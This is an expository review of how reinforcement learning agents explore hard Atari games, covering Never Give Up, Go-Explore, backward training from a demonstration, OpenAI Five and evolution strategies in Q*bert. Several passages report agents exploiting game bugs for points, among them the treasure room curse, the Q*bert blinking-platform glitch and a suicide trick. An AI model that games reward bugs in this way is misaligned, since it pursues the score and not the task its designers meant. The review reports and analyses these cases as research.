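The agent's memory is empty at the start of each episode. At each step, a network condenses the current image into a short list of numbers, which the method compares with the lists already stored in that episode. The bonus shrinks as the number of close matches grows. The network is trained to predict which action the agent took between two consecutive images, so it tends to keep what the agent can influence and drop the rest. An RND error then multiplies the bonus by a factor between 1 and 5, which is higher for places that have rarely been seen in the whole of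 training. The agent can therefore still get a bonus for its first visit to a room in an episode, even if it has visited that room many times in earlier episodes.

A bonus that never fades would keep distorting the agent's play. To avoid this, one network learns 32 policies at once, with the bonus weight β ranging from 0 to 0.3. The policy with β = 0 trains only on the game's points, and the published scores come from that policy.

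After 35 billion frames, Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall over three runs. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues describe it as the first agent to get a positive score there without demonstrations, hand-made features or control over the state of the game. It explored 46 rooms per episode on average. A simpler variant with a single policy and no RND factor scored 15,200, though with a spread of 9,400 between runs.

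Never Give Up averaged 10,400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, the same as R2D2 with a plain RND bonus, so its new kind of novelty made no difference to the average. In this game, its most exploratory policy, with β = 0.3, earned more points than the policy trained on points alone. Scores above about 16,000 require reaching the second level, which takes a long series of moves that give up points now for a gain much later. Some episodes collected those later points, but the points-only policy failed to learn the series even though the exploratory policy was producing examples of it.

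*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) made three main changes. First, it used separate networks for the game's points and the bonus, which kept training stable when the two differed greatly in size. Second, it used a small selection program to choose which of the 32 policies to play at the start of each episode, based on their recent scores. Third, it allowed discount factors up to 0.9999 and trained the agent's memory over longer stretches of play. The resulting agent passed the average human score in all 57 games.

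The Agent57 scores listed in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) took 90 billion frames, or about 47 years of play. In Alien, for instance, Agent57 scored 252,890, compared with 3,094 after 1 billion frames. The same paper presents MEME, a successor that needs less play and scored 83,683 in Alien after 1 billion frames.

Never Give Up used R2D2's protocol, and the description of its experiments does not mention sticky actions, so its scores probably come from games without added randomness. Agent57 inherits most of Never Give Up's settings. With sticky actions, MEME scored 9,429 in Montezuma's Revenge and 7,821 in Pitfall, according to figures collected in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026). A bonus-driven agent can therefore reach Pitfall's treasures even when it cannot rely on a memorized sequence of actions.

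### The same bonuses under one protocol

Most of these methods arrived together with a new learning algorithm, longer training or different test conditions, so it was unclear how much of the progress came from the bonuses. Ali Taïga and colleagues put several of them into the same Rainbow agent and trained each for 200 million frames with sticky actions. Their average scores over five runs were:

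| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts | RND | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
| Pitfall | −5.3 | −6.5 | −1.8 | −15.7 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 4,340 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,646 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,684 | 3,025 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.9 |

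In Montezuma's Revenge the bonuses clearly helped, and the pseudo-counts of 2016 did about as well as the newer RND. In the other six games, neither bonus clearly beat ε-greedy exploration. Both did worse than ε-greedy in Gravitar, and the pseudo-counts were far behind in Private Eye. Over the whole suite of 60 games, the bonuses hurt about as often as they helped. Only noisy networks, which use no bonus, noticeably improved results overall.

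Researchers usually tune their exploration bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, so Ali Taïga and colleagues suspected that the settings were too specific to that game. They retuned two of the methods on five other games and got much the same results. They also extended training to 1 billion frames. On the hard games, scores mostly levelled off or fell, and only RND in Montezuma's Revenge improved with the extra training.

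The experiment isolates the bonus, so it understates how well the complete systems perform. Burda and colleagues had found that RND does much better with a discount factor of 0.999 for the game's points than with 0.99. Ali Taïga and colleagues kept Rainbow's 0.99 and left out RND's separate treatment of bonus and score. These choices and the shorter training may explain part of the gap between their 5,199 points and the original 8,152.

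They explain the weak results elsewhere by how Rainbow learns from rewards it has already found. Rainbow stores its experience and replays the surprising parts more often. If a random move leads to a reward once, the agent can train on that moment many times and does not need a bonus to bring it back there. PPO without a bonus scored 0 in Venture after about 2 billion frames, while Rainbow with ordinary random exploration scored 1,592 after a tenth as many, so random exploration could evidently reach the rewards in Venture. In Pitfall, no agent in the comparison found a treasure to replay.

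### Other games that hide their rewards

In Private Eye, the player is a detective who searches streets and parks for the items of a case. The game is hard because it requires long sequences of decisions. Lintunen and Machado estimate that getting the gun, an important item, takes about 600 decisions in the right order, compared with 70 for the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. The average human scores 69,571. PPO scored 105, RND 8,666, and Never Give Up 100,000.

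Venture adds time pressure because monsters pursue the player. An agent has to explore some rooms quickly, and one that wanders at random tends to die before it reaches the treasure.

Gravitar, in which the player flies a spaceship against the pull of planets, is one of the games that needed only a stronger learner than DQN. PPO without any bonus scored 3,426, slightly above the human average of 3,351.

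In Solaris, rewards come long after the decisions that earned them, so an agent may collect them without learning which of its actions were responsible. PPO, RND and Never Give Up all scored between 3,200 and 5,000, far below the human average of 12,327. In the Agent57 experiments, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues improved on these scores by doubling the length of the stretches of play used to train the network's memory.

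Skiing is the extreme case of delayed reward. The player races downhill between gates, and every missed gate adds five seconds to the time. The only reward comes at the end and depends on the total time. Every finished run delivers this reward, so no agent can fail to find it, but an agent that misses a gate near the top gets no signal at that moment that its result will be worse. In the tests by Ali Taïga and colleagues, Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration scored −22,581 after 10 million frames and −24,988 after 200 million, so it got slightly worse with more training. A low score in Skiing is therefore no evidence of unfound reward, and the low score in Solaris is weak evidence at best.

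### The standing in October 2026

The highest scores now come from a method that explores by search instead of training an agent to explore. Mhammedi and Cohan, of Google Research, run a search that returns to saved game states and continues from the most promising ones, using an RND error to break ties between equal scores. After the search, they train a network, starting it near the end of the best runs and working backwards. With sticky actions, their networks average 196,312 points in Montezuma's Revenge (16% of the human record), 101,972 in Pitfall (91% of the maximum) and 6,436 in Venture.

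This progress depends on being able to put the game back into an earlier state, which an ordinary agent cannot do. In Pitfall, Mhammedi and Cohan also made the search easier by switching off the timer and treating every loss of points as a death. They restored the normal game for training the network and for the final test.

BYOL-Hindsight is the best of the listed agents that use exploration bonuses. Its bonus is designed to ignore unpredictable events. It scored about 14,500 in Montezuma's Revenge and 16,200 in Pitfall, though these figures were read off a graph.

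| Agent | Training frames | Sticky actions | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, ε-greedy | 200 million | yes | 780 | −5 |
| PPO | 2 billion | yes | 2,497 | 0 |
| PPO with RND | 2 billion | yes | 8,152 | −3 |
| R2D2 without bonus | 35 billion | apparently not | 2,300 | −4 |
| Never Give Up | 35 billion | apparently not | 10,400 | 8,400 |
| Search with saved states, then training | 400 to 600 million for the search, more for the training | yes | 196,312 | 101,972 |

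Recent comparisons still mix conditions. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares search methods run without sticky actions to PPO agents trained with them. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that an agent given a bonus for improvement in prediction, rather than for prediction error, starts scoring in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needs 50 million. A re-implementation of Never Give Up scored nothing in 50 million steps, but that is a small fraction of the original's training.

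Little has changed for agents that learn from a single running game, without parallel copies or saved states. Lintunen and Machado built an agent called Wayfarer, which teaches itself longer manoeuvres and then learns when to use them. It trains for 200 million frames with sticky actions. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it beats Rainbow and DreamerV3, a strong agent that learns partly from play it simulates itself, but it does no better than the human baseline in either game.

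In Pitfall, neither Wayfarer nor any of the agents compared with it has a positive return, and Lintunen and Machado know of no single-game agent that does. Wayfarer does not seem to lack skill there. A fifth of the way through training, it had three manoeuvres: one for crossing a deadly puddle, one for leaping over holes and climbing out after a fall, and one for travelling underground. It learned them from changes in what it saw, without needing points. The part of the agent that decides when to use them learns from points, and the agent's returns in Pitfall never rose above zero.

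## How changed search, demonstrations and altered games brought the reward within reach

Networks trained with PPO can collect most of the missing reward in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, although PPO on its own earned 2,497 and 0 points in those games. Researchers changed the experience that PPO learned from by searching the games from saved positions, starting training near the end of a recorded playthrough or, in another game, making a dangerous opponent easier to kill.

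### How agents lose track of places they have found

Ecoffet and colleagues designed their method, Go-Explore, around two explanations for why agents with exploration bonuses get stuck. They call them detachment and derailment.

Detachment means the agent stops visiting a promising area before exploring it fully, then forgets the way back. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts between two mazes. Novelty bonuses lead it halfway through the western maze, until random variation takes it into the eastern one, where it finds new bonuses and trains on those instead. By the time it has explored the whole eastern maze, its network has probably lost the route through the western one. The bonuses along that route are also used up, so the agent has no incentive to return and explore the other half. If bonuses were restored over time, the same thing could happen again.

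Derailment means that the agent's own random moves keep it from getting back to a place it has found. If every move matters, an agent that makes 1% of its moves at random completes a route of 300 moves only about once in 20 attempts. With less randomness it would arrive more often but explore little once it got there. Ideally, a network would act confidently in familiar places and randomly in new ones, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike any they have trained on.

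The evidence for derailment comes from the robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf. Ecoffet and colleagues trained a version of PPO with a count-based bonus on this task, using the same simplified description of the arm and object that Go-Explore used. In all 20 runs they analysed, the arm got both grippers around the object at some point. In 18 of them, it touched the object at least ten times as often as it grasped it, even though grasping still earned some of the highest bonuses. The agent had found the grasp but could not reliably repeat it, and it never collected the reward for placing the object. There is no comparable measurement for detachment, and the case for it rests on the hypothetical mazes and the general tendency of networks to forget.

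### The archive and the search

Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached, so it cannot forget them, and it returns to a place before it starts exploring from there. The archive is divided into cells, each of which groups together similar game situations. At first it contains only the starting position. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring those it has seen less often.
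2. Return to that cell by loading a saved state of the emulator.
3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the character moves some distance.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, along with the saved state, the sequence of actions that led there and the score. If the search has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace the old entry.

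The search uses no neural network. In its simplest form, it doesn't know anything about the particular game either, and gets its cells by shrinking the screen image until similar images become identical. The 2019 version used 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey. The later version adjusts these settings during the search by testing them on a sample of recent images and maximizing

O = H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

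where n is the number of cells the sample falls into, T is the desired number, and H measures how evenly the images are spread over the cells (1 is perfectly even). With too few cells, the search would mistake new places for old ones. With too many, it would fill the archive with near-duplicates.

The chance of choosing a cell is proportional to 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of times the search has reached it. A cell with C = 0 is ten times as likely to be chosen as one with C = 99. Reward is not part of this formula. The score only determines which of several routes to the same cell stays in the archive, so the search keeps expanding through areas that give no reward. In Pitfall, a cell stays in the archive even if the only known route to it loses points, whereas an agent trained on the score learns to avoid that route.

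A second form of the search uses some knowledge of the game. Its cells record the room and the character's position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level, the keys held and the rooms where those keys were found. Small hand-written programs read all this from the screen. Recording the keys helps with the problem of saving them, because an agent's policy has to settle on either opening a door or keeping the key, while the archive can hold both situations and let the search explore from each. The selection formula for Montezuma's Revenge also favours cells with the most keys at a given position, and it cuts a cell's weight by a factor of ten for every level it lies below the highest one reached.

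The search produces sequences of button presses that work only if the game responds exactly the same way each time. Like the Brute's memorized sequences, they would fail under sticky actions. A second phase therefore uses the best sequences to train a network that plays from the screen. Ecoffet and colleagues call this phase robustification and based it on a method two OpenAI researchers had developed for learning from a human player.

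### Training backward from a demonstration

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, recorded one game of about 15 minutes that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. They then trained an agent with PPO, starting its episodes near the end of the recording. Once at least 20% of the episodes matched or beat the recording's score from that point on, they moved the starting point a little earlier. To learn the route to the first key, for example, the agent started right in front of the key, where a single jump was enough, then halfway up the ladder, then on the far side of the skull, and eventually at the beginning of the game. The agent trained on the game's points throughout and got no reward for copying the human.

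In the corridor, this means starting one press away from the prize. An agent pressing at random needs two episodes on average to reach it from there. If one success were enough to learn the right button, the agent could work its way back through all 30 positions in about 60 episodes and fewer than a thousand presses, compared with a billion episodes from the normal start. The number of episodes grows in proportion to the corridor's length, and the number of presses with its square. This may be why OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), the post announcing the result, describes the growth as linear and the later paper as quadratic. Salimans and Chen tested the idea on a similar corridor, where a wrong press sends the agent back to the start. Training time rose exponentially with length under normal training and quadratically under their method.

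Some convergence theorems for policy gradients assume that episodes can start in any state. The method also comes close to meeting this condition, because it starts episodes at many points along one successful route, which is enough for the agent to reach the reward by chance.

After about 50 billion frames, or two weeks on 128 graphics processors, the agent scored 74,500 points. It beat the recording partly by picking up more diamonds. It also used a key that reappeared about nine minutes into the game, which let it take a different route from the human player. In the notes published with the code, OpenAI says that the agent learned to exploit a flaw in the emulator. Salimans and Chen write in their paper that the key reappears after enough time has passed, a feature of the game they had not known about. Their explanation is more specific and seems more likely, so this is at best a doubtful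 example of an agent exploiting a bug.

The result was fragile. With sticky actions the average score fell to 10,000, and with random actions 1% of the time it fell to 8,400. Salimans and Chen lacked the resources to repeat the full run to see how consistent the method was, and OpenAI's post mentions that some runs failed. They also tried Gravitar and Pitfall, but found no settings that worked for the whole recording. They suggest that these games may be harder to make out on the small, low-resolution images the network receives.

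### What Go-Explore scored

Ecoffet and colleagues changed this backward training in several ways. They added sticky actions, so the network had to cope with disruptions from the beginning. They also trained on ten routes from different searches instead of one. In their 2019 experiments, training on a single route that finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge produced a successful network in 40% of attempts, while all five attempts with ten routes succeeded.

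The later version also replaces reward clipping with a single multiplier for each game. It averages the size of the discounted returns along the routes the search found, then scales the rewards to bring that average to 10. Relative sizes stay the same, so a treasure in Pitfall still counts for far more than a minor collision. This is possible only because the search reveals how large a game's rewards are before the network starts to learn.

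Ecoffet and colleagues tested the later version, published in *Nature* in 2021, on 11 games known for hard exploration or in which the best agents still scored below the average human. The table gives its average scores when it used no game knowledge. The search ran without sticky actions, while the trained networks and previous best agents were tested with them.

| Game | Average human | Previous best | Search | Trained network |
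|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Venture | 1,187 | 1,916 | 3,074 | 2,281 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Solaris | 12,326 | 3,282 | 20,306 | 19,671 |
| Skiing | −4,336 | −10,386 | −4,242 | −3,660 |
| Freeway | 30 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Berzerk | 2,630 | 1,383 | 131,216 | 197,376 |
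| Bowling | 160 | 69 | 247 | 260 |
| Centipede | 12,017 | 10,166 | 613,815 | 1,422,628 |

The networks beat the average human in every game. They often outscored the routes they had trained on, partly because PPO is better at picking up small gains and partly because each network could follow the best of its ten routes. In Gravitar and Venture, though, the trained networks failed to collect a good part of the reward that the search had found.

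The Pitfall score is worth about two treasures out of 32. Adding the room and position to the cells made a far bigger difference than any change to the learning method, as the results of the two versions show:

| Trained network | 2019 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, no game knowledge | 43,763 | 43,791 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, with game knowledge | 666,474 | 1,731,645 |
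| Pitfall, no game knowledge | no reward found | 6,954 |
| Pitfall, with game knowledge | 59,494 | 102,571 |

An even earlier announcement from November 2018, Uber's *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, claimed a score of 21,000 points in Pitfall. That test varied only the length of the wait at the start of each game and did not use sticky actions.

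In Pitfall, the 2019 search without game knowledge visited 22 rooms and then stalled. A version that used more shades of grey reached 30 rooms before it ran out of memory. Ecoffet and colleagues blame the game's many places that look alike but require different actions. When the cells included the room number, the search visited all 255 rooms. Even a systematic search can therefore miss reward if it treats different places as the same.

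The trained networks never received the room number, which caused problems in 2019. When training on full-length Pitfall routes failed, Ecoffet and colleagues cut the routes to the first half of the game. The networks trained on these shorter routes averaged 59,494 points, more than the 45,643 points of the best route. The 2021 version scored 102,571 out of a possible 112,000.

In Montezuma's Revenge, Mhammedi and Cohan's more recent networks score higher than Go-Explore without game knowledge, but lower than Go-Explore with that knowledge. In Pitfall, they score about the same as Go-Explore's best result.

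### Bugs that appeared at high scores

In Montezuma's Revenge, every level after the third is almost the same as the third, so an agent that can finish level 3 can keep scoring for a very long time. The 2019 networks trained on routes that ended at level 3, but they finished about 50 levels on average. Without a time limit, the best run finished 1,441 levels and scored 18,003,200 points before it lost its last life.

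At that length, the agent ran into problems in the Arcade Learning Environment that no earlier agent had played well enough to reach. The game's score counter returns to zero after a million points, and the software recorded this as a reward of minus one million. Ecoffet and colleagues corrected the error before measuring their 1.7 million average. Without the correction, training would presumably have taught the network to stop scoring just short of a million.

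Another bug, absent from the original game, stops players from moving on to the next level when they are on their last life. One version of Go-Explore had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return quickly to a room's entrance, since losing a life does not lower the score. It often reached the treasure room at the end of the level on its last life and got stuck there. To avoid this, Ecoffet and colleagues ended that version's episodes at the first death.

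The 2019 search also found a bug in the game, which players call the "treasure room curse". A particular sequence of moves lets the player stay in the treasure room indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. Of 100 searches run without game knowledge, 57 finished the first level, and in 51 of them the highest-scoring route used this bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed those routes before training the networks, so the published averages leave out some reward that the search had found.

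### Returning without saved states

In a blog post written soon after Uber's announcement, Alex Irpan objected that both phases of Go-Explore need a game that can be restored to earlier states. Other agents had to learn without that advantage. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that most reinforcement learning already happens in simulators, where it is easy to save and load states, and that the final policy's ability to handle randomness is what matters.

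They also describe a case where their approach would fail. A robot has to cross a busy highway, and the bridge is some distance away. A search with saved states would eventually find a lucky way through the traffic and keep it because it is shorter than using the bridge. But no policy could follow that route reliably, because the traffic is different every time. They did not find this to be a major obstacle in their Atari experiments.

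The 2021 paper also includes a version that never loads a saved state. It trains a network to return to cells, using a reward of 1 for each intermediate cell and 3 for the final one. These rewards work like the small rewards on the right path in the corridor. The method makes the agent's moves more random only when it has made no progress for a while, so the agent mostly avoids random moves on familiar stretches of the route. With sticky actions throughout, this version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall, and its scores were still rising when training stopped.

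So an agent can find the reward without saved states, although they make the search much more efficient. The experiment does not show how well an agent could do without either saved states or game knowledge, because this version always had the room and position.

### Making Roshan easier to kill

Designers can also change the game itself, rather than where an episode starts. OpenAI did this for OpenAI Five, a team of agents trained with PPO that beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019. In this game, two teams of five heroes fight for control of a map. The map also has a powerful monster, Roshan, that belongs to neither team. Killing Roshan earns gold and an item that revives its carrier, but usually takes several heroes working together.

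In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI explains that its agents were too weak to fight Roshan early in training and had learned to avoid him by the time they were strong enough. This is the same kind of deception as in Pitfall, except that avoiding Roshan was the right choice when the agents learned to do it.

OpenAI solved this by randomizing Roshan's health in training games between zero and the normal value. In some games, even an unskilled team could then kill Roshan with a few blows and collect the reward, so the updates could reinforce the actions that led to it. Games with a healthier Roshan provided intermediate levels of difficulty, much as the moving starting point does in backward training. This example isolates the effect less neatly than the corridor does, because OpenAI also varied many other features of the game.

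### Whether the search was at fault

OpenAI divides the task into two parts. The agent must find a sequence of actions that leads to reward (exploration), and it must remember that sequence and adapt it to slightly different situations (learning). OpenAI concludes that exploration is the harder part in Montezuma's Revenge and similar games such as Private Eye.

The robot arm experiment supports this most clearly. PPO alone had never found the reward, but when Ecoffet and colleagues gave it successful routes to start from, 198 of 200 training runs produced a network that reliably put the object on the right shelf. The task, reward and learning method were the same in both cases. The comparison in Montezuma's Revenge is less exact because the agents also differed in their networks and training time. But those differences can't easily explain a gap between 2,497 and 1.7 million points, especially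 since far longer training had not helped other agents without a bonus.

Gradient-based learning can fail to exploit a reward even after being shown it. Salimans and Chen's agent had a complete recording and still failed in Pitfall and Gravitar. In Montezuma's Revenge, Never Give Up's points-only policy failed to learn from its exploratory policy's examples. Go-Explore's networks needed several routes and billions of frames to learn from what the search had found. In the runs without game knowledge, each search used 2 billion frames, and training the network took another 10 billion in most games.

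In Montezuma's Revenge and the robot arm task, agents therefore failed mainly because their search didn't reach the reward. In Pitfall, finding the reward and learning a route to it were both difficult. Ordinary agents found no treasure, and networks trained on good routes initially had trouble following them to the end.

### What agents still miss compared with human records

With game knowledge, Go-Explore averages above the human record in Montezuma's Revenge and within about 10% of it in Pitfall. Agents have improved considerably since 2019, when the best agent on Toromanoff and colleagues' SABER benchmark was only about 3% of the way to the human record in the median game. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reports an agent that beat the human record in 24 of 57 games after a billion frames but did not beat the other 33.

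An agent can beat the average human in every game and still miss reward that other agents get. Ecoffet and colleagues compared Agent57 with Go-Explore, run without game knowledge, on 11 games. Go-Explore scored higher in seven, including Centipede, where it got 1,422,628 points to Agent57's 412,848. Agent57 scored higher in the other four, including Solaris (44,200 to 19,671) and Gravitar (19,214 to 7,588). Agent57 had about three times as much training and played without sticky actions, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. But in each of these three games, the lower-scoring agent beat the average human with less than half the points the other agent got.

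Nor is the missing reward confined to games with a reputation for hard exploration. Ecoffet and colleagues ran the search phase, without game knowledge, on all 55 Atari games in OpenAI's Gym. It beat the average human in every game and the best published agents in 46 of them, often by a wide margin:

| Game | Search without sticky actions | Best published agent with sticky actions | Average human |
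|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 999,990 | 10,003 | 4,335 |
| Chopper Command | 996,220 | 19,256 | 7,388 |
| James Bond | 200,810 | 4,303 | 303 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 456,123 | 9,901 | 6,952 |
| Battle Zone | 998,800 | 45,610 | 37,188 |
| Seaquest | 539,456 | 64,985 | 42,055 |

Several of these scores are just under a million, probably because the game's counter has only six digits. The agents in the table easily found points in these games, and all beat the average human. The points they missed came after they would normally have lost their last life.

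The search could return to a saved state whenever a move turned out badly, and the game always responded in the same way. Its scores show that the points exist, but a player facing sticky actions may not be able to collect them all. Ecoffet and colleagues did not train networks on the routes for these games because of the cost, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap a trained agent could close.

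## Evolution strategies and the Q*bert glitch

An evolution strategy learns from whole episodes, whereas the trained networks described so far learned from single actions and the rewards that followed them. It makes many copies of a network, changes each copy's weights at random, plays a game with each and moves the original weights towards the copies that scored best. In 2018 such a strategy found a glitch in the Atari game Q*bert that is worth close to a million points, about sixty times what well-known gradient-based agents scored at the time. The experiment is only weak evidence that evolution can find rewards that gradient-based training misses.

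### The canonical strategy

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tested a very simple evolution strategy from the 1970s, which they call canonical. It starts from a network with random weights θ and repeats four steps:

1. Make 798 copies of the network and add random noise to all the weights of each copy. Copy i gets the weights θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of normally distributed random numbers and σ sets the size of the changes.
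2. Play one episode with each copy.
3. Rank the copies by score and keep the best 50.
4. Move θ by a weighted average of the noise in those 50 copies.

The last step is

θ ← θ + σ Σⱼ wⱼεⱼ, with wⱼ = (ln 50.5 − ln j) / Σₖ (ln 50.5 − ln k)

where j is a copy's rank and k runs from 1 to 50. The denominator comes to 47.6. The best copy therefore has a weight of 3.92/47.6, or 8.2%. The second has 6.8%, the tenth 3.4% and the fiftieth only 0.02%.

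These weights depend only on rank. If the best copy scores a million points and the runner-up 5,000, they still get weights of 8.2% and 6.8%. The networks in this experiment have about 1.7 million parameters, and in that many dimensions two random lists of changes are almost perpendicular, so the other 49 copies in the update add almost nothing in the direction of the best one. The updated network has moved about 8% of the way towards the best copy and may not play like it. A lucky find therefore lasts only if later copies repeat it, and once 50 of the 798 copies collect the new reward, they make up the whole update.

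Ranking discards how far one copy outscores another, much as reward clipping discards the size of a reward. But ranking compares total episode scores, so a higher total always ranks above a lower one. If every copy scores zero, the ranking is arbitrary and the weights drift at random.

### Random weights and random actions

*Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) contrasts policy-gradient agents, which make a new random choice at every step, with evolution strategies, which change the weights once at the beginning of an episode. In the experiments with the canonical evolution strategy, each copy always took the action its network rated highest, so all the variation between copies came from their weights.

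*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons why this may help exploration. A copy behaves the same way every time it reaches the same state, which makes it easier to tell whether that behaviour earns reward. Its actions in different states also tend to be related, because one change to the network can affect many of them. For example, a copy might go up wherever it is.

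The effect can be very large in the corridor with thirty choices. Suppose again that a lamp marks the correct button at each position, and that a single weight determines whether the network presses the lit button or the unlit one. An agent that presses at random still reaches the prize about once in a billion episodes. If the noise is as likely to make that weight positive as negative, half of the copies press the lit button 30 times in a row and reach the prize in the first round. Without the lamp, the network would need a separate correct setting for every position, and a copy's chance of reaching the prize would again be about one in a billion.

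Perturbing the weights therefore helps when a simple rule leads to the reward and the network can easily express that rule, which depends partly on the network's design. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that randomly changed copies of DeepMind's Atari network often took the same action whatever was on the screen. They fixed this with virtual batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network using its responses to a fixed set of screens. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used the same fix, with 128 screens from random play.

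The strategy that Salimans and colleagues developed at OpenAI uses the scores of all the copies to estimate a gradient:

∇E[F(θ + σε)] = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

F is the return of an episode, and E is the average over the random noise ε. The left side is the slope of the average return among networks close to θ. To estimate the right side, the method plays an episode with each copy, multiplies the copy's noise by its return and averages the results. In practice, it replaces the returns with their ranks and tests each ε with both signs.

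A policy-gradient estimate instead multiplies the return by a sum with one term for each step of the episode. Salimans and colleagues show that its variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the variance of the evolutionary estimate does not depend on episode length. Their comparison assumes that both methods explore about equally and that individual actions are only weakly correlated with the return. Discounting reduces policy gradients' disadvantage but biases their estimate when actions have long-lasting effects. The evolutionary estimate's lower variance doesn't help until some copy collects a reward.

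### Two exploits in the pyramid

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained networks on eight games: Alien, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They ran the canonical strategy three times on each game, using 400 processors for 10 hours per run, and tested each final network in 30 episodes. They did the same with their own implementation of OpenAI's strategy. When they paired the runs by rank, the canonical strategy scored significantly better in 9 of 24 pairs and significantly worse in 7.

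In Q*bert, the player starts with three lives at the top of a pyramid of cubes. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) summarizes the rules. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and the player advances to the next stage once every cube is the target colour. The player loses a life by touching a purple enemy.

In one solution, the agent collects some points at the start and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it, then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies too. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra life, so it can keep repeating the trick.

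In the other solution, the agent completes the first level and then hops around, seemingly at random. The platforms start to blink and the score climbs rapidly to nearly a million points by the time limit, but the game does not advance to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say they do not know why this happens.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, describes both solutions as bugs and the second as previously unknown. The label fits the second better, because nothing appears to malfunction in the first, where the agent only exploits the way the game awards points and lives. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, said in the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* that the blinking platforms didn't look right, but that he was not familiar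 with the code of the version the agent had played.

The canonical strategy produced three networks for this game, which averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. Only the first average is high enough to have come from the blinking platforms, so one of the three runs found the glitch. That network could not always trigger the glitch, and 22 of its 30 test episodes scored low, which gave its scores a standard deviation of 433,050. Eight episodes at around 970,000 points and 22 at around 6,000 would produce almost exactly this mean and spread, so the mean is not typical of either group.

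The test games seem to have had very little randomness. Each began with up to 30 idle moves, but some networks still got exactly the same score in all 30 episodes, which would be practically impossible with sticky actions. Even with so little randomness, small differences at the start made the network miss the glitch most of the time, so with sticky actions it would probably miss it even more often.

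### Whether gradient-based agents missed the glitch

Published scores from the same period seem at first to show a clear difference between evolution and gradient-based training. A3C and A2C in the table are closely related policy-gradient methods that also learn to predict returns.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Canonical evolution strategy, three runs | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 |
| OpenAI's evolution strategy, re-implemented, three runs | 12,775; 5,075; 4,300 |
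| OpenAI's evolution strategy, original test | 148 |
| DQN | 4,590 |
| A3C | 13,752 |
| A2C | 15,759 |

The first two rows come from Chrabaszcz and colleagues and the others from Salimans and colleagues. Without the first run, evolution would have no clear advantage here, because the second canonical run is only slightly ahead of A2C and all the others are behind it.

The A2C agents averaged 15,759 points in testing, so at most about one episode in 60 could have reached 970,000 points. They therefore did not use the glitch regularly in testing, but a gradient-based agent may still have come across it during training. The test conditions also differed. According to Such and colleagues, the published A3C tests began at positions taken from human play. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that the bug appears after the agent solves the first level in a specific sequence,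 so an agent that starts partway through a game may have no chance to trigger it.

Training conditions matter more for the suicide trick. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and they let episodes continue through all the player's lives so that agents could learn strategies spanning several of them. An agent whose training episodes end at the first lost life, as in some deep Q-learning setups, cannot learn that dying leads to more points later. With clipped rewards, killing the enemy would also count for no more than changing the colour of a cube. Clipping matters less for the blinking platforms, because the points there come steadily and even a clipped total would presumably keep rising.

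A fair comparison would train DQN or an actor-critic agent such as A3C with the same unclipped rewards, the same episodes and a comparable amount of play. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran no such baseline. They directly compared their canonical strategy only with OpenAI's, which also perturbs the weights but missed the glitch in all three runs. They describe OpenAI's strategy as equivalent to a policy-gradient algorithm, but its three failures are only weak evidence against gradient methods. If only one of six runs finds a glitch, and both strategies are equally good at finding it, there is a 50% chance that the successful run will be one of the three that used the canonical strategy.

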